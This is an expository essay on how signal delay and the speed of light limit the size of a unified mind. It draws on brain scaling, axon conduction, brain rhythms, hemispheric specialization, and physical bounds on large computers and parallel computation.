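# Signal Delay and the Speed of Light as Limits on the Size of a Single Mind

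## The argument and the quantities it depends on

Signal delay is the time a message takes to travel from one part of a system to another. Every physical thinking system has some, whether its parts are neurons, transistors or satellites, because the parts are in different places and no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum (299,792,458 metres per second). Several writers on brains, computing and the far future have argued that this delay limits the size of a single mind. They reason that a system that grows large enough must think more slowly, divide its work among semi-independent parts, or stop being one mind.

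Stated that loosely, the limit does not give a maximum size. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. That delay is negligible for a committee, but a computer chip goes through tens of millions of clock cycles in that time. Calculating a maximum size requires knowing which operation the whole system must carry out together and how long that operation takes.

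### The premises and the three conclusions

The argument has four steps:

1. A mind has parts in different places, and some of what it does (reaching a decision, say, or combining what it sees with what it remembers) needs information from parts that lie far apart.
2. A signal between two parts takes at least the distance between them divided by the signal's speed, and that speed cannot exceed the speed of light.
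3. The parts have a working pace of their own, which does not slow down merely because someone adds more parts.
4. So the time to cross the system grows with its size while the pace of the parts stays put, and beyond some size a signal can no longer cross within one step of the parts' work.

Step 2 is physics, so the disputable parts are steps 1 and 3, which concern how often the distant parts must exchange information and which pace to measure the delay against. That pace is usually called the cycle time, the time one basic step takes in the process under discussion. The basic step might be a clock tick in a chip or one period of a rhythm in a brain.

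Step 4 has implications for minds only when combined with an assumption about how the system handles the delay. The system can synchronize, meaning that its parts wait for one another's results. This makes it slower, because every decision that draws on the whole system takes at least as long as the signals take to travel. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) contains this version of the argument, but applies the limit on decision speed only to delay between parts that deliberate together. A one-way link to a distant sensor or limb does not slow deliberation, although the agent receives information late and acts late.

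Alternatively, the parts can keep working without waiting for each other. Each does most of its work on local information and occasionally sends the others a summary, which makes the system more modular. Local work continues at full speed, but each part acts on somewhat outdated information about the others.

A slow mind is still one mind, and so is a modular one; the human brain already has specialised regions. The claim that delay makes the system less unified, to the point of dividing it into several minds, needs a further premise about how soon the parts must exchange signals to count as one mind. The longest interval that a given theory of mind allows for this exchange is called the coherence window here. Its length varies between theories, and physics does not determine it.

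*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reaches all three conclusions. It reports on a June 2025 meeting at MIT where about 25 people, including astronomers, engineers, computer scientists and philosophers, discussed hypothetical intelligences built as swarms of machines powered by the energy around supermassive black holes. Messages between parts of such a swarm could take from days to years. The participants expected fast local processes with slower global reasoning on top, and local specialization with only sparse exchange across the whole. They also thought latency might matter more than available power in determining whether the result is one intelligence or "a looser federation of sub-minds".

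The report also contains a dissenting view that a coherent mind may have no maximum size, provided its architecture can adapt to ever-growing delays. This view conflicts less with the rest of the report than it seems. A mind that adapts by letting its global reasoning slow down avoids the "less unified" conclusion, but the "slower" one still applies to it. The dissenters reject the idea that delay must eventually break a mind up, and the four steps above do not contradict them on that point.

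The argument can also hold the size fixed and increase the mind's speed, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in *Superintelligence* (2014). Light is roughly a million times faster than a jet plane, so to a digital mind running a million times faster than a human one, a message crossing the globe would seem to take about as long as the same trip by jet seems to a human passenger. Bostrom suggests that very fast minds that need to talk often might move into computers in the same building.

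### Latency, bandwidth and signal speed

Latency is the time between sending a signal and its arrival, including travel and any handling along the way. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. People often run the two together under the word "speed", but they enter the delivery time separately. A message of N bits, over a link with latency L and bandwidth B, arrives in full after roughly

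L + N/B

More bandwidth shrinks only the second term. That term is already tiny for a short message, so the only useful ways left to reduce the delay are to move the parts closer together, use a faster signal or cut the handling time.

Curtis and colleagues work through a case in which bandwidth and latency diverge about as far as they can. A radio channel one gigahertz wide carries a few gigabits per second, so sending ten terabytes, the capacity of a modest hard drive, takes around a day. A courier spacecraft full of storage media could carry vastly more. In their example, a swarm orbits one parsec (about 3.3 light-years) from a black hole of ten million solar masses. Light from the centre reaches the swarm in about 3.3 years, whereas one orbit at that distance takes about 30,000 years. At roughly a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes, transmitting the data by radio takes as long as the courier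 takes to complete an orbit. With a bigger load, the courier has the higher bandwidth, but its latency is still thousands of times worse. It would be adequate for moving an archive but useless for a conversation, or for anything else in which each message depends on the last.

The size argument concerns latency, so adding bandwidth does not answer it. *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong around 2011, argues for a size limit on fast minds, but a commenter thought it had blurred latency and bandwidth. The commenter added that latency matters a great deal on theories that treat consciousness as an essentially serial process, so a mind whose hardware stretches from Earth to the moons of Jupiter may be possible, but a single consciousness stretched that far probably is not.

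The size limit also depends on whether the delay is one-way or round-trip. A signal that only informs another part crosses the system once, but a part that needs an answer before it can continue must wait for two crossings. For a given time budget, the second crossing halves the system's maximum diameter and cuts its volume by a factor of eight, so two estimates of the limit can differ widely even when they assume the same physics.

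The fastest signals in axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, travel at about 120 metres per second, and signals in thinner or uninsulated axons are slower. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. In a post to a mailing list for network operators, Beckman (2024) divides the vacuum speed by the refractive index of the glass, 1.4682, to get 204,190 kilometres per second, or 4.9 microseconds per kilometre. Light in a vacuum takes 3.3 microseconds per kilometre. Signals in electrical cables travel at a similar speed to light in fibre, at 59 to 77 per cent of the speed of light, according to a note in Bostrom's book.

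A signal in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of the speed of light, some 1.7 million times faster than a signal in the fastest axon. Delays calculated from these speeds are minimums, because they leave out the time spent handling the signal along the way. Beckman points out that most routers and switches on the internet convert light into electricity and back, which adds latency each time.

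### The latency ratio

Whether a delay is long depends on what it delays. Sandberg (1999), in *The physics of information processing superobjects*, a review of the physical limits on planet-sized computers or "Jupiter brains", measured this with a single ratio. *Matrioshka Brains*, a set of course notes that draws on the paper, gives it as

S = size / (signal speed × cycle time)

Size here means the system's largest dimension, and cycle time is the time it takes to perform one calculation. Size divided by signal speed is the time a signal takes to cross the system, so S is the number of cycles that pass during one crossing. When S is low, the whole machine can act as a single element, as a small computer chip does. When S is high, the parts run out of step, because by the time a result from one side reaches the other, the first side has completed many more cycles.

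For the human brain, the notes use a size of 10 centimetres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a cycle of one millisecond. A signal then crosses in one millisecond, so S equals 1. This result is tentative because each input is a choice. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg uses delays from a few milliseconds up to 100 milliseconds and neurons that fire up to 100 times a second, and gets a range from 0.1 to 10. A brain rhythm of four cycles per second, combined with the one-millisecond crossing, would give 0.004. Under all these choices, the brain's delays and its working rhythms are within a few powers of ten of each other, which is far from true of most large machines.

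Sandberg's post gives an S of about 0.3 for a microprocessor with a one-nanosecond cycle and signals that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Clocks have since become faster. According to *Limitations of performance of Exascale Applications and supercomputers they are running on* (2018), a signal can no longer cross a chip within one clock period, and it can take several hundred periods to cross a stadium-sized supercomputer. Those supercomputers still do useful work, so an S above 1 is evidently tolerable for at least some kinds of calculation.

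The LessWrong essay applies much the same ratio to societies. When messages took months to cross a continent, the delay was more than a billion times a neuron's millisecond timescale, and languages and cultures drifted apart faster than news could travel between them. A signal now gets around the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, a few hundred times the neuron's timescale, and according to the essay the drift has probably reversed. This history is suggestive about modularity but is weaker evidence about the unity of minds, because the people involved were always separate minds.

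### From the ratio to a size

Setting S to 1 turns the ratio into a maximum size, the coherence limit for the operation in question. Sandberg's post does this for a sphere of radius R whose signals travel at the speed of light, c. The two farthest points are 2R apart, so a signal between them takes 2R/c. If it has to arrive within one cycle of length t, then 2R/c < t, and therefore

R < ct/2

If the far side must also reply within the same cycle, the signal must travel 4R, and the limit falls to R < ct/4.

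In one nanosecond light travels 30 centimetres. A system that has to act as one unit on a nanosecond cycle can therefore have a radius of at most 15 centimetres, or 7.5 if it needs replies. The limit grows in direct proportion to the cycle time:

| Cycle time | Largest radius, one-way signal | Largest radius, signal and reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 femtosecond | 0.15 micrometres | 0.075 micrometres |
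| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m | 75 m |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 75 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 3,000 km |

The last row describes a planet about the size of the Earth, which could act as one unit about 25 times a second if its signals needed no replies.

These are worst-case figures, because they require the two most distant points to communicate. The average distance between two random points in a sphere is 36R/35, about half the diameter, so a design that could tolerate late messages from its outermost parts might be nearly twice as wide. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) derives a bound of the form D ≤ κvθ, where D is the diameter, v the signal speed, θ the time available and κ a factor that depends on which parts must communicate with each other. Bennett treats every required exchange as a round trip. If all parts must exchange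 signals directly with all others, κ is 1/2, which for signals at light speed is the same as R < ct/4. If they need only exchange signals with a central hub, κ is 1 and the permitted diameter doubles, because no message has to travel farther than the radius.

The cycle time also has a lower limit. Sandberg applies the same reasoning to the smallest components. A transistor has to work as one element, so its cycle cannot be shorter than the time a signal needs to cross it. Fast cycles therefore require small components as well as a small machine.

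Sandberg allows for computers larger than the bound. Their delays are long compared with their local processing, as the Web's are, and a designer can arrange them as hierarchies of subsystems, each synchronized internally. A system can also be larger if the operation that needs all of it runs more slowly. In *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic*, Shainline (2018), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes the relevant cycle to be one oscillation of the whole network, during which it integrates information from all its parts. For hardware that computes with electrons and communicates with light, Shainline calculates that a network with the area of a large data centre, 100,000 square metres, could do this a million times a second. At four times a second, a rate at which the human cortex integrates information, the network could cover the surface of the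 Earth.

Both results are easy to check. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, which is roughly the side of a square of that area. The farthest point on the Earth's surface is 20,000 kilometres away, so a round trip in fibre takes just under 0.2 seconds. At four cycles a second, each cycle lasts 0.25 seconds, which is long enough for that trip.

### Bostrom's comparison

The best-known figures on the subject come from a passage in Bostrom's book, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Bostrom asks how large a system can be if a signal must be able to travel between any two of its elements and back in under 10 milliseconds. A biological brain would have to be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system could be 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, which is about the size of a dwarf planet and eighteen orders of magnitude larger than the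 limit for a biological brain.

The figures follow from the round-trip rule, which allows five milliseconds each way for a ten-millisecond round trip. A nerve signal at 120 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in that time, and a sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of 0.113 cubic metres. For the machine, the main text mentions optical communication at the speed of light, but according to an endnote the calculation assumes 70 per cent of that speed, a realistic value for cable or fibre. The signal then covers 1,050 kilometres in five milliseconds, and a sphere of that diameter has a volume of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres. At the full speed of light the volume would be 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. At 70 per cent of light speed, the machine's signals travel about 1.75 million times as fast as the brain's, so its volume is larger by the cube of that number.

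The argument depends on the 10-millisecond delay. The same passage gives the peak firing rate of neurons as about 200 times a second and the clock rate of a microprocessor as about 2 billion cycles a second. Ten milliseconds is therefore about two cycles for the neuron and 20 million for the chip. Bostrom's dwarf-planet-sized computer has the same delay as the brain in seconds, but its delay is about ten million times longer when measured in cycles of its own hardware.

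If each system instead gets a round trip of two of its own cycles, the brain's limit is still 0.6 metres across. The machine has one nanosecond for the round trip, half of it each way, which at 70 per cent of light speed limits its diameter to 10.5 centimetres. The largest machine then has a volume of 0.6 litres, against 113 for the largest brain. It is nearly 190 times smaller by volume because its signals are 1.75 million times faster but its cycles are 10 million times shorter.

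Both calculations are correct. Bostrom's shows how much larger a machine could be than a brain if both worked at a brain's pace. Every 10-millisecond step could draw on a dwarf planet's worth of hardware, while each piece of that hardware completed 20 million ticks of local work. Bostrom probably had this advantage in mind, since the passage lists things digital minds could do better. But the calculation gives no reason to think that a mind running at the speed of its chips could be nearly that big.

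The size limit in the LessWrong essay also depends on which operation has to involve the whole mind. The essay considers a mind a billion times faster than a human one and concludes that its core would have to fit inside a desktop computer case, though it could keep a larger store of knowledge farther away and tolerate the delay. The essay gives the distance light travels per clock cycle as 3 centimetres, but the correct figure is 3 millimetres for the processor it describes, which runs at 100 gigahertz and takes 100 cycles to do one second's worth of human thinking. The conclusion about the desktop case still holds if the operation that needs the whole mind is a full second of subjective thought, which lasts one nanosecond of real time, long enough for light to travel 30 centimetres. If the whole mind had to act together on every clock cycle, it would have to fit inside a pea.

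### Cycles in AI systems

In present-day AI, the cycle could be a clock tick, a layer, a token or a training step. A chip is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and each tick of its clock lasts a nanosecond or less. A model's parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. Most of them belong to layers, which are stages of calculation that each wait for the previous one to finish with a piece of data before starting on it. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and usually writes them one at a time, each depending on those before it. A training step is one update of the parameters, computed from a batch of data. The size of a whole training run is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The four cycles take very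 different lengths of time, so the same group of chips has a different latency ratio for each, and a delay that would severely slow the work inside a layer may add little to the length of a training step.

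## Conduction delay in brains and brain-like hardware

Mammalian brains differ in volume by a factor of about 17,000 but are made of much the same kinds of cell. This makes them the best available evidence on what happens when a thinking system grows while its parts stay the same.

### Axon thickness, speed and volume

The speed of a nerve signal depends mainly on the axon's diameter and on whether it has myelin, a fatty insulating sheath with small gaps in it. A myelinated axon boosts the signal only at the gaps, which usually makes it much faster than a bare axon of the same thickness. *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing* (Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer, 2013) describes signal speed in myelinated axons as roughly proportional to their diameter. A brain that doubles in width therefore needs axons about twice as thick to keep its delays from growing.

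Doubling an axon's diameter quadruples its cross-section, so doubling its length too gives it eight times the volume. A brain twice as wide also has eight times the volume, so the thicker axons would still fit if their number stayed the same. But larger brains generally have more neurons, and so more axons.

Suppose a brain is 60 per cent grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and their local connections, and 40 per cent white matter, which is mostly long myelinated axons. Now double the number of neurons, and let each one keep its share of grey matter and its long axon. If the axons stay as thin as before, the brain grows to 2.25 times its old volume and 1.31 times its old width, and delays rise by 31 per cent. If the axons thicken enough to hold the delays constant, the volume of each axon grows with the cube of the brain's width, which means in proportion to the volume of the whole brain.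 Writing V for the new volume as a multiple of the old one,

V = 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 × V

which gives V = 6. Twice as many neurons now need six times the space, because every thickening widens the brain, lengthens the paths and calls for more thickening. With 2.5 times as many neurons the equation has no solution, since the white matter alone would fill the whole brain at any size.

Real brains avoid this by thickening only a few of their axons. Buzsáki and colleagues give figures for the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. In humans the great majority of its axons are thinner than 0.8 micrometres, but the thickest 0.1 per cent can exceed 10. The hemispheres of a mouse are 5 to 10 millimetres apart, so a signal at 5 metres per second crosses in one or two milliseconds. Human hemispheres are 70 to 140 millimetres apart. To cross in the same time, a signal would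 have to travel at about 70 metres per second, which requires an axon 14 times as thick, with nearly 200 times the cross-section. A brain has room for a few axons of that size. Even so, white matter has grown faster than grey matter in mammalian evolution, from 6 per cent of the volume of the neocortex in hedgehogs to over 40 per cent in humans.

Thicker axons and heavier myelin also steeply increase a fibre's energy use, even when it is not carrying signals, according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*.

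### Crossing times from shrews to whales

Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling*, compared white matter in mammals ranging from shrews to whales. They measured axon widths in microscope images of the corpus callosum and used them to estimate how long a signal would take to cross the brain. Larger species have a smaller share of compact, slow, unmyelinated axons and a larger share of large, fast, myelinated ones. The fastest axons cross the neocortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, and this time varies only a few-fold between species, but the crossing time for the average myelinated axon rises rapidly with brain size.

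Among primates the compensation looks weaker. Caminiti, Ghaziri and colleagues (2009), in *Evolution amplified processing with temporally-dispersed, slow, neural connectivity in primates*, compared the callosum in macaques, chimpanzees and humans. Axons were slightly thicker in chimpanzees than in macaques, but no thicker in humans than in chimpanzees, although the human brain is much larger. The expected delay between the hemispheres therefore doubles from macaque to human, and the spread between the fastest and slowest axons grows about threefold. They also found that thick axons join areas for movement, touch and vision, while thin ones join prefrontal and parietal areas. So the slowest links between the hemispheres include those of the prefrontal cortex, which does much of the brain's planning.

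Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues (2015), in *The corpus callosum in primates*, extended the comparison to 14 species of monkeys and apes, including humans, whose brain masses differed by a factor of 97. Using electron microscopy, they estimated that signals cross in 3 to 9 milliseconds along axons at the 95th percentile of thickness and in 11 to 38 milliseconds along the median axon. If brains of different sizes had the same shape, a 97-fold difference in mass would make the paths about 4.6 times as long. The longest estimated time is 3 times the shortest for the thick axons and about 3.5 times for the median ones, so thickening seems to have offset only part of the extra distance, as Phillips and colleagues also conclude for both groups.

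These figures are calculated from anatomy. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* reports direct timings of signals between the hemispheres of rats, which are comparable to the times other researchers have measured in humans by magnetic stimulation of the brain. The similarity suggests near-perfect compensation for brain size, but mainly in the fast axons, which electrical recordings tend to pick up. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, a study of three human brains and one macaque brain, reports that such recordings therefore underestimate the share of slow axons. The timings support Wang and colleagues on the fast minority of axons but reveal little about the rest. The study of human and macaque brains also suggests that slow axons may have benefits of their own, so a brain's long delays are not necessarily a defect.

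Conduction is only part of the delay, because each neuron along the route also takes time to respond. Itoh, Konoike and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebral cortical processing time is elongated in human brain evolution*, recorded electrical responses to sounds from the scalps of humans and other primates. The human responses came later, as the researchers had predicted because they expected signals in a larger cortex to pass through more neurons. Thicker axons would not remove the time those neurons take to respond.

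### Brain rhythms as cycle times

Large groups of neurons become more and less excitable together, in regular rhythms. Inputs that arrive in the excitable part of the cycle have more effect, so a rhythm sets a window in which signals from different places can combine. Slow rhythms can involve most of the brain, while fast ones usually stay local. The period of a rhythm is therefore a reasonable cycle time for a brain, and it differs for each scale of operation.

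Buzsáki and colleagues collected recordings from many mammals and found that brain rhythms barely change with brain size. Every pattern known in humans also occurs in the other mammals examined, mostly at similar frequencies. They argue that results from distant areas have to arrive within the receiving area's time window, so a larger brain must either widen the window, which slows it down, or speed up its long-distance signals. The slow waves of activity that sweep from the front of the brain to the back travel at 1.2 to 7 metres per second in humans, compared with 0.02 to 0.1 metres per second in rats.

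The rhythms stay fixed because of the properties of the parts. Neurons take a similar time to add up their inputs in small and large brains, and muscles contract at similar speeds. How connections strengthen also depends on the order and spacing of signals over short intervals. This supports the third premise of the size argument, that the parts work at the same speed when their number grows.

The main exception is theta, a rhythm of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Its frequency is 6 to 10 cycles per second in rodents, 4 to 6 in carnivores and 1 to 4 in humans. Buzsáki and colleagues suggest that the structure of the hippocampus may explain these differences. The neocortex can grow by adding modules with mostly local connections, but the hippocampus is a single module whose cells connect widely across it, so its longest connections lengthen as it grows. They speculate that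 the resulting delays slow theta. If they are right, the same brain has responded to delay in two ways, with a more modular neocortex and a slower hippocampus.

The latency ratio of a brain depends heavily on the choice of rhythm. A crossing of 25 milliseconds, near the middle of the range that Phillips and colleagues estimated for median axons, takes a tenth of a cycle at four cycles per second. It takes a full cycle at 40 per second, in the gamma band of fast local rhythms, and nearly three cycles at 110 per second, the frequency of short bursts called ripples in the human hippocampus. An axon that crosses in five milliseconds takes only 0.2 of a gamma cycle. Researchers have observed gamma rhythms in step between the hemispheres, and a minority of fast axons may be enough to keep them synchronized.

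Synchronized rhythms are weaker evidence of integration than they appear, though. Buzsáki and colleagues cite simulations in which groups of at least three oscillators, linked in both directions and with similar natural frequencies, synchronize despite the delays between them. Each can then match the others without having received their latest signals. Two regions could therefore oscillate together while exchanging information that is several cycles old.

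### Ringo's conjecture and its tests

If most axons between the hemispheres are slow, work that needs many quick exchanges would go faster within one hemisphere. Ringo and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, proposed this as an origin of hemispheric specialization, the tendency of each half of the brain to handle different tasks. They calculated that a myelinated fibre of average size between the human temporal lobes has a one-way delay of over 25 milliseconds. One crossing might be tolerable, but a calculation in which the two sides pass signals back and forth until they settle on an answer would need several, and four would take over a tenth of a second.

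The faster fibres could carry some of this traffic, but there are too few of them for detailed work. Ringo and colleagues therefore expected the machinery for each detailed, time-critical task to gather in one hemisphere, and tasks that share machinery to gather in the same one. They predicted that larger brains would be more specialized, and named elephants and cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) as cases to check.

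They also built a simulation, described in Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues' *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* (2014). Small-brain and large-brain versions of an artificial neural network with two halves learned to tell patterns apart. When the researchers cut the connections between the halves, performance fell faster and further in the small-brain version. Each half of the large-brain version had learned to rely less on the other. This shows that the mechanism can work in a simple learning system, but not that it shaped real brains.

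Hänggi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in people. They scanned 138 adults with a form of MRI that traces fibre bundles, and compared the 69 larger brains with the 69 smaller ones. The larger brains had stronger connections within each hemisphere but only marginally stronger connections between them, and the difference held within each sex. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* reports a similar trend across 14 primate species with a 350-fold range in brain size. Larger brains had sparser long-range connections and more left-right asymmetry in their wiring. Both results fit the conjecture, but they would also fit if long fibres were limited because of the space they take up, regardless of delay. Ringo had made that argument too.

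The most direct test of the behavioural prediction gave a mixed result. In *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023) gathered data on paw, hand or forelimb preference in 28 species. They preregistered the predictions that species with larger brains would have fewer animals without a preference, more left-preferring animals and more right-preferring ones. Species with larger brains did have more right-preferring animals, but they had fewer left-preferring ones, and brain mass did not predict the share without a preference (p = 0.53). An analysis using neuron numbers, which were available for 17 species, showed the same pattern.

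Ocklenburg and colleagues call this partial support. The result for animals without a preference counts for more than the other two, because the conjecture predicts stronger specialization but not which side should be preferred. A shift from left to right needs another explanation, and the researchers suggest that social animals benefit from sharing a preferred side. However, limb preference is only one kind of specialization, and not the one that callosal delay should affect most. The sample also over-represented primates and included no elephants or cetaceans.

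Individual differences suggest some link between the callosum and handedness. In *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, Chauvel, Uszynski and colleagues (2025) scanned 49 chimpanzees and found that animals without a clear hand preference scored higher on a measure of how directionally ordered the tissue is in the front and middle of the callosum. This comparison does not test the effect of brain size or measure any delays.

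For cetaceans, the best anatomical evidence comes from a single animal. *Diffusion tractography reveals pervasive asymmetry of cerebral white matter tracts* (Wright, Theilmann and colleagues, 2017) describes a scan of the preserved 2.1-kilogram brain of a 27-year-old bottlenose dolphin. Most of the fibre tracts compared were lopsided. One had 79 per cent of its traced fibres on the right, and part of another had 94 per cent on the left. Cetaceans also have a small callosum for their brain size, and toothed whales can sleep with one hemisphere at a time. Wright and colleagues read the scan as support for Ringo's conjecture, but they name other possible causes. An animal that must surface to breathe and watch for predators may benefit from hemispheres that work independently, regardless of any delay.

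Dolphin behaviour is also consistent with specialization. *Behavioural laterality in foraging bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* reports a strong side bias in how the animals turn when they feed, but leaves its connection to the hemispheres unclear. *Lateralized cerebellar connectivity differentiates auditory pathways in echolocating and non-echolocating whales* reports that dolphins and belugas use their left sound-producing organ for social calls and their right one for echolocation clicks. It also describes direct data on specialization in the cetacean cortex as limited.

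The evidence from elephants is weaker. Hänggi and colleagues included six elephants in a cross-species comparison and took the overall result to suggest that the human pattern might extend to other animals. But they divided the cross-sectional area of the callosum by the volume of the whole brain. An area divided by a volume falls as an object grows, even if its shape stays the same, so a low value for elephants would be weak evidence of reduced connection. Cetacean brains fit Ringo's prediction, but this does not show that delay is the reason, and the elephant comparison is inconclusive.

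### Shainline's neuronal pool

Ringo's argument concerns work that a brain does better locally. Shainline asked the complementary question of how many neurons can take part in an operation that involves the whole network. If signals travel at speed v and the network oscillates f times a second, a signal covers a distance of v/f in one cycle. Shainline takes this distance as the diameter of the "neuronal pool", the set of neurons that could oscillate together. If each neuron is w wide, then v/f divided by w is the number that fit in a row across the pool, and in n dimensions the pool contains

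N = (v/wf)ⁿ

This amounts to setting the latency ratio to one and counting the neurons that fit.

Shainline checks the formula against the human cortex, which is a folded sheet, so n is 2. The inputs are a signal speed of 2 metres per second, a theta rhythm of 6 cycles per second and a neuron width of 2.4 micrometres. The formula gives 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons, close to the measured 1.6 × 10¹⁰.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the neuron width is derived from the same neuron count. Shainline obtains w by dividing the area of the cortex, 0.095 square metres, by its 1.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons and taking the square root. When this w is substituted into the formula, the neuron count appears on both sides and cancels. That leaves only a comparison between the distance a signal travels in one cycle, v/f, which is 0.33 metres, and the side of a square with the area of the unfolded cortex,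 which is 0.31 metres.

Those lengths are close, but the result depends on the inputs. Shainline puts theta at 4 to 8 cycles per second, which gives a pool of 4.3 × 10¹⁰ neurons at the low end and 1.1 × 10¹⁰ at the high end. Shainline also notes that synchronization might require a reply within the cycle, which would halve the diameter and reduce the pool to 4.8 × 10⁹ neurons, less than a third of the cortex. Signals also do not have to travel along the unfolded sheet, because long axons take shortcuts through the white matter. The check shows that the size of the cortex is of the right order for its signal speed and slower rhythms, but not that delay set that size.

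Replacing nerve signals with light multiplies the signal speed v by 150 million. The synapses (connections between neurons) in Shainline's proposed superconducting hardware would be about a thousand times as wide as biological ones, which offsets part of the gain. At the same frequency and in two dimensions, the optical pool would still contain about ten billion times as many synapses as the biological one.

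Light has a second advantage for networks that need many connections. In a randomly connected network of a million neurons, each neuron needs over a thousand connections for a signal to travel between any two neurons in two steps on average. An ordinary electronic circuit can drive only about ten others directly. Designers of electronic brain-like chips therefore make neurons share communication lines, where queuing delays the signals. A pulse of light can split among thousands of destinations without this delay.

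The ten-billion-fold advantage disappears in Shainline's data-centre-sized network, because the network runs at a million cycles per second rather than a few per second. At Shainline's synapse width, a single layer of that size holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁴ in the human cortex, assuming 10,000 per neuron. The machine would have about as many synapses as a cortex but would integrate them over 100,000 times as often. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (Shainline, Chiles and colleagues, 2018) gives a figure of 100 trillion neurons for a data centre. That would require stacked layers or denser circuits, because a single layer with the density of the paper's one-centimetre chip design, which has 8,100 neurons, would hold about 8 trillion.

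Shainline acknowledges that power would be a more immediate obstacle than delay. The hardware would consume an estimated 10 watts per square metre, or one megawatt for a single layer covering 100,000 square metres. Cooling it to liquid-helium temperature takes roughly a kilowatt per watt of heat, which brings the total to about a gigawatt.

All of this was a design in 2018. Engineers had made some of the components, including light-guiding circuits that linked 10 inputs to 100 outputs, but Shainline said the largest near-term hurdle was integrating light sources and detectors with the electronic neurons.

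In the Earth-sized version, regions the size of a data centre would each complete about 250,000 cycles during one cycle of the whole network. Shainline also considers asteroids, which are cold and contain suitable materials. An asteroid-sized network 60 kilometres across could oscillate as a whole a thousand times a second. Shainline thinks a network spread over the asteroid belt would probably not form a single cognitive module, because signals between asteroids can take several seconds or longer. The messages would be more like speech between people, and the belt would be a community of separate minds.

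That conclusion depends on the assumption that the asteroids run at a thousand cycles per second or more, which makes a three-second delay at least 3,000 cycles long. By the same formula, asteroids a billion metres apart could belong to one pool if their shared rhythm had a period of 3.3 seconds or more.

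## How the speed of light limits parallel computation

A parallel computer divides a job among many processors that work at the same time. Shainline's formula gives the number of neurons that can share one rhythm, and much the same geometry limits how many processors can contribute to a single result, whatever they are made of.

### The light-cone bound

Suppose a computation has to deliver its answer at a particular place within a time t. A processor farther away than ct cannot affect the answer, because even a signal it sent at the very start would arrive too late. So all the processors that contribute lie inside a sphere of radius ct. If at most ρ of them fit into a unit of volume, their number is at most

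N = (4π/3) ρ (ct)³

With one processor per cubic centimetre, about 113,000 can contribute within a nanosecond and 113 million within ten. If the processors are laid out in a plane, as the circuits on a chip nearly are, the sphere becomes a circle and the number grows only with t². At one processor per square centimetre, about 2,800 can contribute within one nanosecond and 280,000 within ten.

The bound depends on a maximum density as well as a maximum speed, as *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) points out. If processors could shrink without limit, any number of them would fit close enough to contribute. The bound also applies to quantum hardware, because quantum information cannot travel faster than light, according to *On the Limits of Distributed Quantum Computing* (2025).

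Distant processors also have less time to work, since they must send off their results early. The total number of steps all the processors can contribute grows as t⁴ in three dimensions (t³ for their number and another t for their working time) and as t³ in a plane. So a job that takes a single processor T steps takes many processors a time at least proportional to T^(1/4) in three dimensions and T^(1/3) in a plane. Fisher published this result in 1988. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, considers it reasonably tight, whereas many physical limits on computing are too loose to matter in practice.

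Ignoring constant factors, a job of a trillion steps takes at least 10,000 parallel steps on a flat machine and at least 1,000 on a three-dimensional one. Markov adds that the third dimension gives this advantage only if the number of layers grows with the machine, so chips with two or three layers don't benefit. *Realizable Circuit Complexity* (2025) derives a stricter bound for three dimensions by accounting for heat removal.

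### When more processors make a machine slower

*Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium* (Karp, Jansson and colleagues, 2024) treats a supercomputer as a block of material with computing power and memory spread evenly through it. A job's running time is then the sum of the time for arithmetic, the time for moving data in from an outside memory, and the time for signals to travel between parts that exchange data. The first two usually shrink as the job uses more of the block, but the third grows.

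A simplified version leaves out the outside memory. If W is the total number of steps in the job, P is the number of processors, and a signal passes one processor per step, then crossing a cube of P processors takes P^(1/3) steps and

running time = W/P + P^(1/3)

A trillion-step job finishes fastest on about 2.3 billion processors, which take about 1,750 steps, three quarters of them for signal travel. A trillion processors would take 10,000 steps, almost all of them for signal travel. The shortest possible time grows with W^(1/4), which agrees with Fisher's bound.

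The standard algorithm for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, has the same optimum. Matrix multiplication combines two square tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, into a third. The standard algorithm takes about n³ multiplications, or a trillion if n is 10,000. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (Stout, 2024) proves that in three dimensions it runs fastest on about n^(9/4) processors, a billion in this case, in time proportional to n^(3/4). Cleverer methods for ordinary numbers reduce the time to n^(2/3), but Stout calls their constant factors impractically large.

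In a plane, no method or amount of extra hardware can bring the time below order n. The n² entries of a table occupy an area of at least n² units, so some entries of the two tables are about n units apart, however the designer arranges them. At least one number in the result depends on two such entries. Stout credits this argument to Gentleman.

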